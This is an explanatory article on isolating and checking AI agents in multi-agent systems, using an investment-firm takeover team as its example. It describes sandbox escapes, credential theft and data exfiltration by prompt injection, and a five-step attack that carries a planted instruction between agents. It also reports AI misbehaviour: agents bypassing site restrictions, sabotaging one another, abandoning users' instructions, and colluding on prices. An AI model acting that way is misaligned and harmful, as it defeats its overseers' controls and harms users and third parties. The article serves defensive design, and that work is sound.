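Most of the published failures involve configuration errors. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) found that leading models reliably escaped containers with common configuration errors, but OpenAI has disclosed that models also escaped a sealed sandbox during a test through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a search of recent internal tests found no model that had broken through the company's own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources, although models had exploited various configuration errors.

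In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models did not have to break out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left it connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

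The models in those tests were told to attack computers and ran without the usual safeguards against it. An agent writing a memo has no such instructions, though an attacker who took control of it could supply some. Ordinary tasks have also led to unintended actions on real websites. In October, Anthropic reported cases that mostly involved Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company considers the impact minimal but has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

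A model's own caution cannot replace these limits. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes RedCode, a test of 19 models on more than 4,000 cases. The agents refused risky operating-system commands more readily than code with subtle flaws. A program that quietly copies a customer list into the wrong folder would be the kind they refused less often.

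Anthropic now asks organisations that run its cybersecurity tests to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to have the model look for weaknesses under close human supervision, with no internet connection. An investment firm does not need tests on that scale, but before the first real deal it could at least try to open the data room from the research agent's sandbox and an outside website from the spreadsheet agent's sandbox.

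### The openings in a working sandbox

Every working sandbox has openings for files, network traffic, tools and credentials. The developer decides what may pass through these openings, whichever of the technologies described above is used. A virtual machine with the whole company's shared drive attached protects that drive no better than a container would.

Files usually enter through a mount, which makes a folder from outside the sandbox appear inside it. A read-only mount lets the agent open the files but not change them. Claude Cowork mounts only the folder the user selects. According to OpenAI's documentation, its hosted sandboxes copy in the input files the developer lists, and publish anything the agent leaves in an output folder as a copy that nobody can alter. For the takeover, unchangeable copies would also show which version of the workbook the memo relied on.

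A mounted folder can contain settings as well as documents. Anthropic received reports that Claude Code had processed a project folder's settings before the user had agreed to trust the folder, and in one case a setting could start a command. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's decision before processing the settings. The takeover documents also come from outsiders, so the software that opens them should ignore any settings or macros they contain.

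Network access is easiest to control with an allowlist, which names the only addresses a sandbox may contact. In OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, the list can hold up to 100 exact host names, with no wildcards. If a site redirects to a different address, both addresses need an entry. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an allowlist of domains and request methods for the company's coding agent, Codex, so a developer can let the agent fetch pages but not submit forms.

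Default internet access differs even between OpenAI's own products. Codex tasks in the cloud can use the internet during setup, but OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains that the agent then works offline unless the user changes the setting. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes allow all outgoing traffic unless the developer restricts it. A developer who moved the spreadsheet agent from Codex to a hosted sandbox without checking the default could connect the data room to the whole internet.

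An allowlist can also allow more than its author intended. Security researchers showed Anthropic that a malicious file could make Claude Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's account. The upload went through Anthropic's own file service, which had to be on the list because Cowork used it. Anthropic then added a proxy, a program that relays network requests and can check or change them. The proxy accepts only the login token issued to the virtual machine Cowork is running in. InfoQ concludes that allowing a domain grants access to every function available there.

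Data can leave a sandbox without an attacker. In Perot and Chen's demonstration, an agent took a screenshot of a website, found that its chat interface could not display the image, and uploaded it to a public image host so that it could reply with a link. That website was public, but an agent that did the same with a chart of the target company's revenue would have published confidential figures, even with gVisor working correctly.

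Tools create a less obvious opening because many run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* explains that some MCP connections start from the developer's environment and others from OpenAI's service. The sandbox's network rules do not cover traffic that never passes through it. To keep the spreadsheet agent off the web, the developer therefore has to block its network access and remove its web-search tool. An example in Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* explicitly switches off web search and web fetching for an agent that reviews contracts.

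### Keeping secrets outside

Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, need the most care because an attacker can use a stolen one from anywhere. In Anthropic's first design for Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents, the code Claude wrote ran in the same container that held the credentials. To steal them, an attacker needed only a prompt injection that got Claude to read its own environment. With the tokens, the attacker could start new sessions without the original restrictions.

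Anthropic responded by making the tokens unreachable from the sandbox. When an agent calls an outside tool, the call goes to a proxy with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the real credential from a vault, a protected store for secrets, and contacts the service. The agent gets the result without handling the credential. Perplexity also keeps passwords and keys outside its sandboxes. It reports that many of the ready-made sandboxes it evaluated isolated programs well but left such secrets exposed.

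OpenAI warns that moving a secret from a vault into the sandbox defeats the purpose of the vault, because code the agent writes can read it there. A self-hosted sandbox must contain one key to connect to OpenAI's service, but that key authorises nothing else.

An Anthropic exercise showed why a model's judgement is not enough to protect secrets. A phishing message led an employee to give Claude Code instructions that included sending cloud login details to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from a genuine user and looked like work, so it contained few signs of an attack. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI security, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that credentials which never enter the sandbox "can't be exfiltrated", whoever or whatever caused the attempt.

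A proxy hides a credential from the agent but still lets the agent use the access that credential gives. An agent that cannot read the data-room password can still request every document in the data room through the proxy. How much access each credential should give is a separate decision.

### Rules for the three agents

For the takeover job, the developer could write these rules:

| | Research agent | Spreadsheet agent | Document agent |
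|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mounts | Its brief | Its brief, the data room and the firm's Excel template | Its brief, copies of the notes and workbook, and the firm's memo template |
| Writable folder | `/output/notes` | `/output/workbook` | `/output/memo` |
| Network access | Public websites, through a proxy that records every request | None | None |
| Tools outside the sandbox | Web search; messages | Messages | Messages |
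| Credentials inside | None | None | None |

The model's control loop runs outside all three sandboxes, so the two agents without network access can still work. Software outside the sandboxes also copies finished files from one agent to the next. Because the analyst has uploaded the documents, the spreadsheet agent doesn't need to connect to the seller's data-room service. If new accounts arrived every week, the developer could let the agent reach only that service, through a proxy that adds the login and permits only downloads.

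An allowlist of websites would not suit the research agent, because nobody knows beforehand which pages it will need. Its safety depends on having no confidential data. NVIDIA's *Where Secure Agent Workspace Fits* similarly recommends keeping private data out of sandboxes that use the public web. Sandboxes with private data should have an allowlist, a broker that holds the credentials, and human review before the agent writes to other systems. NVIDIA adds that these measures reduce theft but do not prevent other harm, such as an agent deleting files it is allowed to change.

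The research agent does receive one secret, the firm's interest in this company. If the brief names the target and mentions a bid, those details could end up in search queries that outside companies record. The orchestrator could instead ask for market shares across the whole industry and leave the word "takeover" out of the brief.

The document agent matches neither of NVIDIA's descriptions because it receives both confidential figures and text from the web. It has no network access of its own, so it can send data out only through its messages and its memo. This makes the messages row the most important in the table.

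### Which products separate their agents

Few products apply different rules to each agent in this way by default. The table below covers five products from the companies discussed so far, plus OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, which developers can use to build their own products. The Codex entries draw on OpenAI's *Cloud environments* and *Subagents*. The Perplexity entry relies on press reports, including Techzine's *Perplexity Computer assigns tasks to AI agents*.

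| Product | What each agent has to itself | What the agents share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightwave | A gVisor sandbox with its own file system | The data room, the firm's templates and the coordination layer | Brightwave |
| Claude Managed Agents | Its conversation history; its own tools, if the developer defined the agent in advance | The sandbox, the file system and the stored credentials | Anthropic |
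| Claude Code | A worktree, if the user asks for one; members of agent teams get none | The computer the session runs on | Anthropic |
| Codex subagents | Its own sandbox settings, such as read-only access, if the developer specifies them | Otherwise, the sandbox policy of the main session | OpenAI |
| Codex cloud | One container for each task | No stated separation between subagents within a task | OpenAI |
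| OpenAI-hosted sandboxes | One workspace for each session | Everything within a session | OpenAI |
| Perplexity Computer | One microVM for each task | No stated separation between subagents within a task | SiliconANGLE; Techzine |

Of these products, only Brightwave promises every agent its own environment by default. Its description, from March 2026, does not say how the coordination layer checks what passes through it. Willison complains that companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. For example, Brightwave says an agent is "isolated enough that nothing escapes", but the finished files have to leave the sandbox.

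In Claude Managed Agents, the agents in a session have separate conversations but use the same sandbox and files, according to Anthropic's documentation from late 2026. A developer can give the data-room connection to the spreadsheet agent alone, but once that agent saves a document to disk, any other agent with file tools can open it. The service also lets the main agent create new "inline" subagents during a job, and these receive the main agent's tools. This feature is on by default, so a developer who wants a fixed set of permissions has to switch it off in two places and list the permitted agents instead. For the takeover, it would be safer to run the research agent in its own session and copy only its notes across.

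Codex has a similar problem. A developer can make a reviewing agent read-only in its configuration file. But if the user loosens the sandbox rules during the session, Codex applies the looser rules to any subagent it starts afterwards, even when that agent's own file is stricter. A user who is tired of approval requests could therefore remove a restriction that the developer considered permanent.

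Perplexity's arrangement protects one customer's task from another's, and it keeps an attacker who takes over one task from reaching earlier, unrelated research. The reports do not mention a separate virtual machine for each of Computer's subagents. Perplexity could provide them, since SPACE can branch a session into several sandboxes. Until Perplexity documents how subagents use this feature, buyers should assume that an attacker who takes over one subagent can reach all of the task's files.

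### What separate machines leave in common

Agents on separate machines can still interfere with one another through anything they can all change. In August 2026, Anthropic tested this with three copies of the same model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine ran a program that each copy had to rewrite in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about one another. Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use, and ran it 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

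With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another's accounts and disguised their own code as another agent's. Running the agents on three separate machines did not prevent this because they had administrator rights on a fourth.

Anthropic counted a truce only when all three agents agreed on how to end the conflict. Mythos 5 reached one in 98% of its runs, the only exact rate Anthropic gives in its text. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, so fewer than half ended in a truce. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview settled within two hours, but a settlement could also mean that one agent had locked the others out or that all but one had given up.

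Even the high rate for Mythos 5 should be read with some caution. In some runs, one agent won by force before restoring the others' access and negotiating. In several others, the agents held a contest to see whose version ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. No user had agreed to the terms that ended the fighting.

Agents on a takeover team could have a milder conflict over a workbook they can all edit. If their briefs set different year-ends, the document agent and the spreadsheet agent could keep "correcting" each other's columns. Under the rules above, the document agent receives only a read-only copy, so it has to send a query, and the orchestrator can then see the disagreement.

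Running agents on separate machines also doesn't make them think differently. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a parallel version of the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive. More than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have warned one another.

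Agents that make identical choices can overload whatever they share. When Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, they all tried to get ahead by sending requests many times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Four research agents that pick the same website at the same moment could likewise get the firm blocked from it.

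For the takeover, shared blind spots are probably a bigger concern. If the spreadsheet agent misreads an ambiguous clause about the target's debt, a checking agent that runs the same model may well misread it too, and the analyst would take their agreement for confirmation. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different contexts and will not all run the same model. The takeover agents' different briefs already help a little. A checking agent that runs another company's model would probably help more, but it would mean sending confidential documents to a second supplier.

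Cutting the direct channels between agents does not always stop them from coordinating. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, but even without any channel they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public list of offers.

Isolation also does not check the content of permitted messages. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentKernel* that an instruction planted in a tool's output is well-formed data and breaks no system-call rule. When the document agent opens the research notes, the operating system checks only whether the program may read the file, whatever the notes tell the agent to do.

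## How results pass from one agent to another

Research notes can mislead the document agent even if nobody has planted anything in them, because the agent usually doesn't see the source pages. How much a receiving agent can check depends on the form of the handoff.

### Five forms of handoff

| Form | Takeover example | What the receiver sees | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary returned to the orchestrator | Two paragraphs on competitors | The subagent's conclusions | The pages behind them, conflicting evidence and doubts |
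| Direct message between peers | "The growth rate in row 12 looks wrong" | One statement or question | The reasoning that led to it |
| File copied between sandboxes | The workbook | The whole file as it was at that moment | Later corrections, and the reasons for the author's choices |
| Reference to a shared store | The workbook's location | Whatever the store holds when the receiver opens it | The version the sender meant, if someone has changed it since |
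| Structured record with fixed fields | A revenue figure with its currency and year | The contents of each field | Anything that has no field |

A summary loses more information each time another agent summarises it. Anthropic compares this to a "game of telephone" and recommends that subagents save reports, code and charts in external storage and send the orchestrator only a short reference. The document agent can then open the workbook itself instead of relying on the orchestrator's description. But if the spreadsheet agent corrects a formula while the document agent is writing, the memo may quote figures from both versions. The reference should therefore include a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, so that the receiver can tell whether the file has changed.

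Direct messages can distract agents, as when Anthropic's early research agents interrupted one another with too many updates. *MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for proving mathematical theorems in which subagents exchange only structured files. Each subagent can write only in its own folder, so later agents cannot alter its work, and two agents cannot get stuck in an endless argument. The drawback is that even a quick question has to go through the orchestrator.

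Structured records work only if the model fills them in correctly. *MASLab* (2025) tested one team design with a small, older model, Qwen-2.5-14B. On two of three benchmarks, answers in the wrong format caused more than half of the failures. Current models probably do much better, but the developer still has to decide how to handle a record in the wrong format.

### One revenue figure, sent in two ways

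Under its brief, the spreadsheet agent could take no figures from the web. Suppose the analyst now asks what the target would be worth if it were priced like a competitor that another buyer acquired, so the orchestrator allows one sheet of outside figures. The competitor, an invented Canadian company called Tarnbrook, sold for US$360 million in 2026. The target's annual revenue is US$100 million, and the spreadsheet agent needs Tarnbrook's 2025 revenue for the comparison.

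The research agent finds a Canadian newspaper article from March 2025 and sends this sentence:

> Tarnbrook had revenue of $250 million last year.

The newspaper meant Canadian dollars, and "last year" meant 2024. The spreadsheet agent is working in 2026 on a workbook in US dollars, so it reads the sentence as US$250 million for 2025 and enters 250 in cell C4. The formula `=C2*B4/C4`, where C2 is the target's revenue and B4 is Tarnbrook's sale price, then values the target at $144 million. The document agent writes in the memo that Tarnbrook's sale price implies this value, and the analyst has no sign that anything is wrong.

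Tarnbrook's revenue for 2025 was in fact C$300 million. At an exchange rate of US$0.72 to the Canadian dollar, that is US$216 million, and the target is worth $167 million by this method:

| Figure in the formula | Revenue in the formula | Value of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Correct currency and year | US$216 million | $167 million |
| Correct currency, wrong year | US$180 million | $200 million |
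| Wrong currency, correct year | US$300 million | $120 million |
| Both wrong | US$250 million | $144 million |

The two mistakes partly cancel out, so a reviewer who corrected only the currency would move the result from $144 million to $200 million, which is further from the right answer.

As a record, the same finding looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | 250,000,000 |
| Currency | CAD |
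| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2024 |
| Source | Address of the article and the sentence with the figure |
| Retrieval date | 9 November 2026 |

A program can now compare the fields with what the sheet needs before the value reaches a formula. Here the period is wrong, so the program rejects the record and the spreadsheet agent asks for the 2025 figure. When that figure arrives in Canadian dollars, the program converts it. If the newspaper later corrects its article, the retrieval date helps show whether the figure came from the earlier version.

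The record can still be misleading. If the research agent enters "USD" by mistake, the figure will look complete but be wrong. The article might also mention that Tarnbrook has since sold a division. The sentence could have included this, but the record has no field for it, so adding a free-text field would help.

The source and date are the first entries in the figure's provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and which agents changed it. When the spreadsheet agent converts the figure, it should keep the original value and add the exchange rate and the rate's date. The analyst can then trace the $167 million in the memo to a cell, then to the record, and then to the article.

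An agent can invent a source as easily as a figure, so software should fill in as much of the provenance as possible. The research agent's proxy already logs every request. A program could take the address and retrieval date from that log and save a copy of the page. The agent would then supply only the value, the currency and the period.

Provenance records should cover ordinary programs as well as agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system from Microsoft. In 25 of them, a content filter blocked a call by the orchestrator, and the script running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In the dataset, 4 of these failures were labelled as the orchestrator's fault and the other 21 as another agent's.

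### The Agent2Agent protocol

If all the agents belong to one product, its developer can design the record freely. Agents from different suppliers need a common format, so Google published the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026 and that more than 150 organisations support the protocol. In August, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, the protocol for how an agent uses a tool. A2A covers how one agent delegates work to another, and assumes that neither can see the other's tools, memory or plan. The investment firm might need A2A if it bought its research agent from an outside company.

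Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the fields of each object. These are the main ones:

| Object | What it is | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | A piece of work that one agent does for another | ID and status | Artefacts, message history, metadata |
| Message | One turn of communication | ID, sender's role and content | IDs of the task, the conversation and related tasks; metadata |
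| Artefact | An output of the task | ID and at least one part | Name, description, metadata |
| Part | A piece of content in a message or artefact | Text, a file's raw bytes, a web address or structured data | File name, file type, metadata |

Each part holds only one of the four kinds of content, and most forms of handoff fit one of them. The sentence about Tarnbrook would be text, a copied workbook would be raw bytes, a reference would be a web address, and the revenue record would be structured data.

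In the Tarnbrook example, the orchestrator sends the research agent a message asking for the company's revenue. The research agent opens a task, whose status changes from "submitted" to "working". If the request doesn't name a year, the agent can set the status to "input required" and ask. The orchestrator replies using the same task ID, and the work continues. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A completed task contains an artefact with the revenue record.

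The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends putting results in artefacts and forbids agents to rely on messages for critical information. An agent that loses its connection may miss some status messages, and the other agent does not have to save them. If the research agent mentioned the sale of Tarnbrook's division only in a status message, the warning might never reach the workbook, so it belongs in the artefact, next to the figure.

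A developer can also misread the sender's role, because "user" marks a message from the agent that requested the work, even if no person wrote or saw it. The orchestrator's question about Tarnbrook would be labelled "user" even though the analyst had never heard of the company.

A2A doesn't ensure that the content of a handoff is precise. An artefact containing only the ambiguous sentence about Tarnbrook is valid, because the protocol doesn't require a source, currency or date. Developers can add these fields as structured data or metadata, and can define a protocol extension to standardise their format.

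According to *Life of a Task*, a guide to the protocol, a finished task cannot restart. To correct the 2024 figure after the spreadsheet agent rejects it, the orchestrator starts a new task in the same conversation and refers to the old task. Each artefact then belongs to exactly one task, which makes it easy to trace. The new artefact gets a new ID but should keep the old name, and the protocol doesn't record that one replaces the other. The orchestrator has to record the replacement itself, or an agent may pick the older artefact.

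### What else is in the file

Office files make it easy to share more than the sender intended. An Excel workbook in .xlsx format is a compressed package of smaller files that describe its cells, formulas, comments and links. If the spreadsheet agent copies the target's customer list into a sheet of the workbook to calculate what share of revenue comes from the ten largest customers, then hides that sheet, the document agent receives the name of every customer even though it needs only that percentage for the memo.

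Hiding a sheet changes only what Excel displays. A stronger setting, "very hidden", also removes the sheet from the menu that people use to reveal hidden ones, but a program that reads the file can still find it. Confidential data can also remain in less obvious places:

- A pivot table, which summarises rows of data, often stores a copy of those rows. They can stay in the file after someone deletes the original sheet.
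- A link to another workbook usually comes with the values Excel last read from it. The link's address may also contain folder names that reveal a client or a project.
- Comments and tracked changes may hold remarks that the author meant only for colleagues, such as the highest price the firm would pay.
- The file's properties can include the names of the author and the company.
- A chart pasted from Excel into a Word memo can bring the whole workbook with it.

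The last of these matters because the memo may be shared more widely than the workbook. If the firm sends the memo to a bank that might finance the takeover, the bank could also receive the financial model behind the chart.

The analyst and an agent can also see different things in the same spreadsheet. The analyst sees the visible sheets, while an agent that extracts the text with a program may also receive the hidden ones. An attacker could use this difference to hide instructions, but it also causes honest mistakes. An agent might quote a forecast from a hidden sheet without knowing that its author had rejected it.

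Formulas cause another difference, because a cell usually stores both the formula and the result Excel last calculated, and a program may read either. The Python library openpyxl, which agents often use to build workbooks, writes formulas but does not calculate them. If the document agent reads the results before another program has recalculated the workbook, it finds empty cells. If someone changes a workbook without recalculating it, the cells can contain old results. The spreadsheet agent should therefore recalculate the workbook and check it for errors before passing it on.

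Removing everything except the visible values would solve the confidentiality problem but create an accuracy problem. Brightwave's spreadsheet agent, for example, puts its sources in cell comments, so this would delete them too. It would be better to keep two files: the full workbook for the analyst, and a new file for the document agent with only the memo's figures and their sources. Building a new file is safer than deleting parts of the old one because the developer doesn't have to think of every place where data might remain.

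### How errors spread without an attacker

An agent that receives a report has to decide how far to trust it. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with an agent that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information about the situation came from four simulated scouts, whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decisions. Anthropic did not warn the agent that any source might be unreliable, so it had to notice contradictions between the reports.

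As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible result. Their success depended on overlap between reports, which the takeover team largely lacks. Only the research agent reads the web, so the spreadsheet agent has nothing to compare the figures it receives with. Giving two research agents the same question could reveal a contradiction, at least if they used different sources.

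Anthropic's experiment in which groups of four agents had to pool their facts tested the opposite mistake, ignoring an agent that is right. Over 400 cases for each model, only groups running Mythos 5 usually used facts that a single member knew. Anthropic compares the results to research on human groups, whose members often don't mention a fact that only they know, or don't insist on it once the others seem to agree. Telling every agent to be more sceptical would help against the lying scout but make it even harder for one agent to persuade the others.

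In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied failures in seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in system design, misalignment between agents (for example, one ignoring what another has told it), and poor checking of the result. They used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are far weaker than current ones, but several studies from 2026 still use their list.

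One of these, *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), estimated how often a single handoff goes wrong. It used Cemri and colleagues' larger collection of 1,642 runs, leaving out two systems whose handoffs it could not count. Between 2.3% and 5.6% of handoffs went wrong, depending on which failures it included. These small rates add up over many handoffs. In ChatDev, where agents play the roles of a software company, a typical run had about 20 handoffs, and 62% of runs had at least one such failure.

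If each handoff fails independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of h handoffs fails is 1 − (1 − q)^h. For a takeover job with six handoffs, that chance is between 13% and 29%. The true figure is probably lower with current models. The formula is also a simplification, because one misunderstanding can cause the next, so failures are not always independent.

Some of the old failures persist in newer systems. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the list to agents that could consult a stronger model, and found that the most common failures were ignoring another agent's input and checking the result incorrectly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that worked in a chain to estimate a probability. The later agents gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.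 A document agent could similarly turn one uncertain sentence in the research notes into a firm claim in the memo.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compiled a newer list from 3,211 failed group discussions on subjects such as medicine, finance and coding. They also examined 500 discussions that reached the right answer and found at least one error in 91% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. The main difference was whether the agents recovered. They persisted in a wrong understanding of the question in 60% of the failed discussions but only 8% of the successful ones. They agreed too early in 71% of the failed discussions, compared with 20% of the successful ones.

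Many of the failures began in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers. Agents should therefore work out their own answers before reading anyone else's. In the takeover job, a checking agent could calculate Tarnbrook's revenue in US dollars from the source before opening the workbook. The study's exact percentages may not apply to a takeover team, because its agents debated the same question instead of dividing a job, and it used open-weight models, several of them small.

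### Checks on receipt

The check that takes the least compute uses a schema, which describes the fields a record must contain and the values each may take. A program can reject a revenue record with no currency before any model reads it. MechMath runs similar checks on the format of a proof to avoid wasting model calls on badly formed drafts. A schema would still accept "USD" in the Tarnbrook record, because the code is valid even though the currency is wrong.

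A source check compares the record with the original page. A program can confirm that the quoted sentence appears in the saved copy and contains the right number, but it takes a model or a person to recognise that a Canadian newspaper's dollar sign probably means Canadian dollars. The check catches the research agent's misreadings but not mistakes in the article itself. For figures that affect the price, the orchestrator could ask for a second source, preferably the company's own accounts, since two newspapers may have copied the same press release.

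A second agent can review the first agent's work. Anthropic finds that this works well in many fields because the reviewer needs only the file and the criteria, not the history of how the first agent produced it. The most serious failure Anthropic describes is a reviewer that tries one or two things, sees them succeed and approves the work. To prevent this, Anthropic suggests requiring a complete set of checks, including some with inputs that should fail. A developer could also occasionally insert a record with the wrong currency to see whether the reviewer rejects it.

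Reviewers also fail for other reasons. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, some accept an invented fact without question, and others start from the same inputs as the author and reach the same wrong decision. A reviewer may also approve a correct answer to the wrong task because an earlier handoff garbled the assignment. To prevent this, the orchestrator should give the reviewer the analyst's original request as well as the author's brief.

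AI reviewers also overlook errors when the evidence is spread out. *MASIF* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to look for errors at each step of 1,828 multi-agent runs. Two people checked 45 of those runs and found 21 errors that it had missed. The missed and disputed cases often depended on evidence from distant parts of the run. For a takeover memo, the currency might be on the first page of the notes and the calculation in the last sheet of the workbook, so it is better to give the reviewer both together.

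A reviewer that runs the same model as the author helps when it has evidence or a test that the author didn't use. It can open the article, recalculate the formula, or start without the author's reasoning, as Cognition's code reviewer does. When it has only the author's inputs, it tends to repeat the author's error. If it sees only the sentence "Tarnbrook had revenue of $250 million last year" and the formula, it will probably approve both.

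A reviewer running a different model would have the same difficulty with that sentence, so access to the evidence may matter more than the choice of model. In Pitre and colleagues' tests on questions that require facts from several documents, letting the agents look up information cut the failure rate from 75% to 36%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly improve results. A different model is most useful when the evidence is available but ambiguous. Teams running a single model communicated better but more often failed to correct their errors, which suggests that their members shared blind spots. For this reason, MechMath sends parts of its proofs to different models for blind testing.

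MechMath also controls when other agents may see a result. A file stays in its author's folder until it has passed the system's checks and the orchestrator has approved it, so a faulty draft can't spread while an agent is still working on it. The orchestrator relies on the checks and passes the file to the next agent without reading it, which keeps the orchestrator's context small.

This kind of approval is only as reliable as the checks behind it. MechMath can translate a proof into Lean and have a computer verify it. It solved 11 mathematical problems in two months, though that success reflects the whole design, not just the handoff rules. No program can verify a company valuation in the same way. If the takeover orchestrator approved every record that matched the schema, it would also release records with the wrong currency.

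The takeover team could divide the checks so that no reviewer needs access to both the web and the data room. A reviewer in the research agent's part of the system, without access to the data room, would compare each record with its article. After the orchestrator released the record, a program without internet access would check that the workbook used the right value, currency and period. A second reviewer would compare the memo with the workbook. The analyst would still have to judge whether Tarnbrook is similar enough to the target for a meaningful comparison.

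## How an instruction planted by an attacker spreads between agents

The checks on the Tarnbrook figure are there to catch honest mistakes. Someone who controls a web page that the research agent reads can try for more than a wrong figure. Suppose a rival of the target company wants its customer list and publishes an article about the market, with an instruction for AI agents in the text. The instruction has to reach the spreadsheet agent, and the list has to come back to the research agent, which takes five steps:

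| Step | What the attacker needs | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The research agent opens the page | A page that ranks well in searches on the target's market | A preference for known sources |
| 2. The notes carry the instruction on | An agent that obeys the text or copies it as a finding | A model that leaves it out; a record with no field for requests |
| 3. The orchestrator turns it into an assignment | A request that looks like part of the job | A comparison with the analyst's original request |
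| 4. The spreadsheet agent reads the customer list | An agent that can open the data room and trusts its assignments | A copy of the data without customer names; the analyst's approval |
| 5. The research agent looks up the customers on the attacker's website, which records the names | A message that takes the list back to the research agent | A rule against messages from the data-room side to the research agent |

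The theft fails if any step fails. But the attacker never has to break into the channels between the agents. As *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out, an agent that has taken in the instruction passes it on in its ordinary messages.

A less ambitious attack could take fewer steps. If the seller only wants the memo to recommend a higher price, the notes have to mislead the document agent, but that agent needs no extra access to write a misleading memo, and nothing has to be sent back to the web.

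### Getting into the research notes

The attacker first has to get an instruction in front of the research agent, which takes little luck because that agent's job is to open web pages that nobody has checked. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have already documented instructions planted on public pages.

Getting the agent to obey is harder. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested recent models on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. When the attacker pursued the same fixed goal regardless of the agent's task, less than 1% of first attempts succeeded against each of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the attacker instead sought a wrong result close to the one the task called for, the success rates were 3.4% to 13.7%, rising to 7.5% to 32.4% over three attempts. An instruction to email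 a stranger would therefore probably fail with the research agent, while text that nudges it towards the wrong market share has a better chance of working.

Some slightly older models did much worse on legal work, which is closer to a takeover memo. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attacks succeeded in almost 60% of cases against GPT-5.4 and about 10% against Claude Opus 4.6. Planted text got GPT-5.4 to add damaging admissions to legal filings in up to 88% of cases. The attacks in the two studies differ, so the figures don't show how much models have improved.

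Where an agent finds a planted instruction also affects whether it follows it. In *LivePI* (2026), a test of five models, instructions behind links to code repositories succeeded in all four attempts with four of the models, while those in emails succeeded in only 2% to 20% of cases. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the wording fixed and changed only the location. An agent running GPT-5.4 followed instructions placed in a project's documentation or to-do file 2.6 times as often as those in a code or data file. The most effective locations differed between agents, and even advanced models playing the attacker could not reliably pick the best one, so a real attacker would have to guess or try several.

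Guo and colleagues also found that when agents did not follow an instruction, they mostly ignored it without explicitly rejecting it. In step 2, the research agent can therefore pass an instruction on without obeying it, for example by copying it into the notes as something the article recommends. This means that even an agent that resists prompt injection well can spread an attacker's instruction to other agents.

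An agent writing a short note may also drop the instruction as irrelevant, so the attacker has to make it look like information needed for the memo. Fixed fields make this harder. The free-text field that would have preserved the news about the division Tarnbrook sold could also carry an attacker's instruction.

### Why a colleague's report is more convincing

An instruction planted in a web page may look out of place because it comes from an unfamiliar site, sits in hidden text, or addresses the reader in the middle of an article about market shares. Those signs disappear once the research agent paraphrases the instruction in its notes, where it has the same tone as the rest.

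The same loss can occur inside a single agent. Coding agents summarise their own conversation when the context window fills up, a step known as compaction. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) followed planted instructions through these summaries until released coding agents acted on them. A program that manages an agent's long-term memory chooses what to store, so a developer can filter those choices. A summariser has to process the whole window and turns it into one text, which leaves the developer no such place for a filter. In a handoff, the developer can at least send the source page's address and a saved copy along with the notes, but these help only if the receiving agent uses them.

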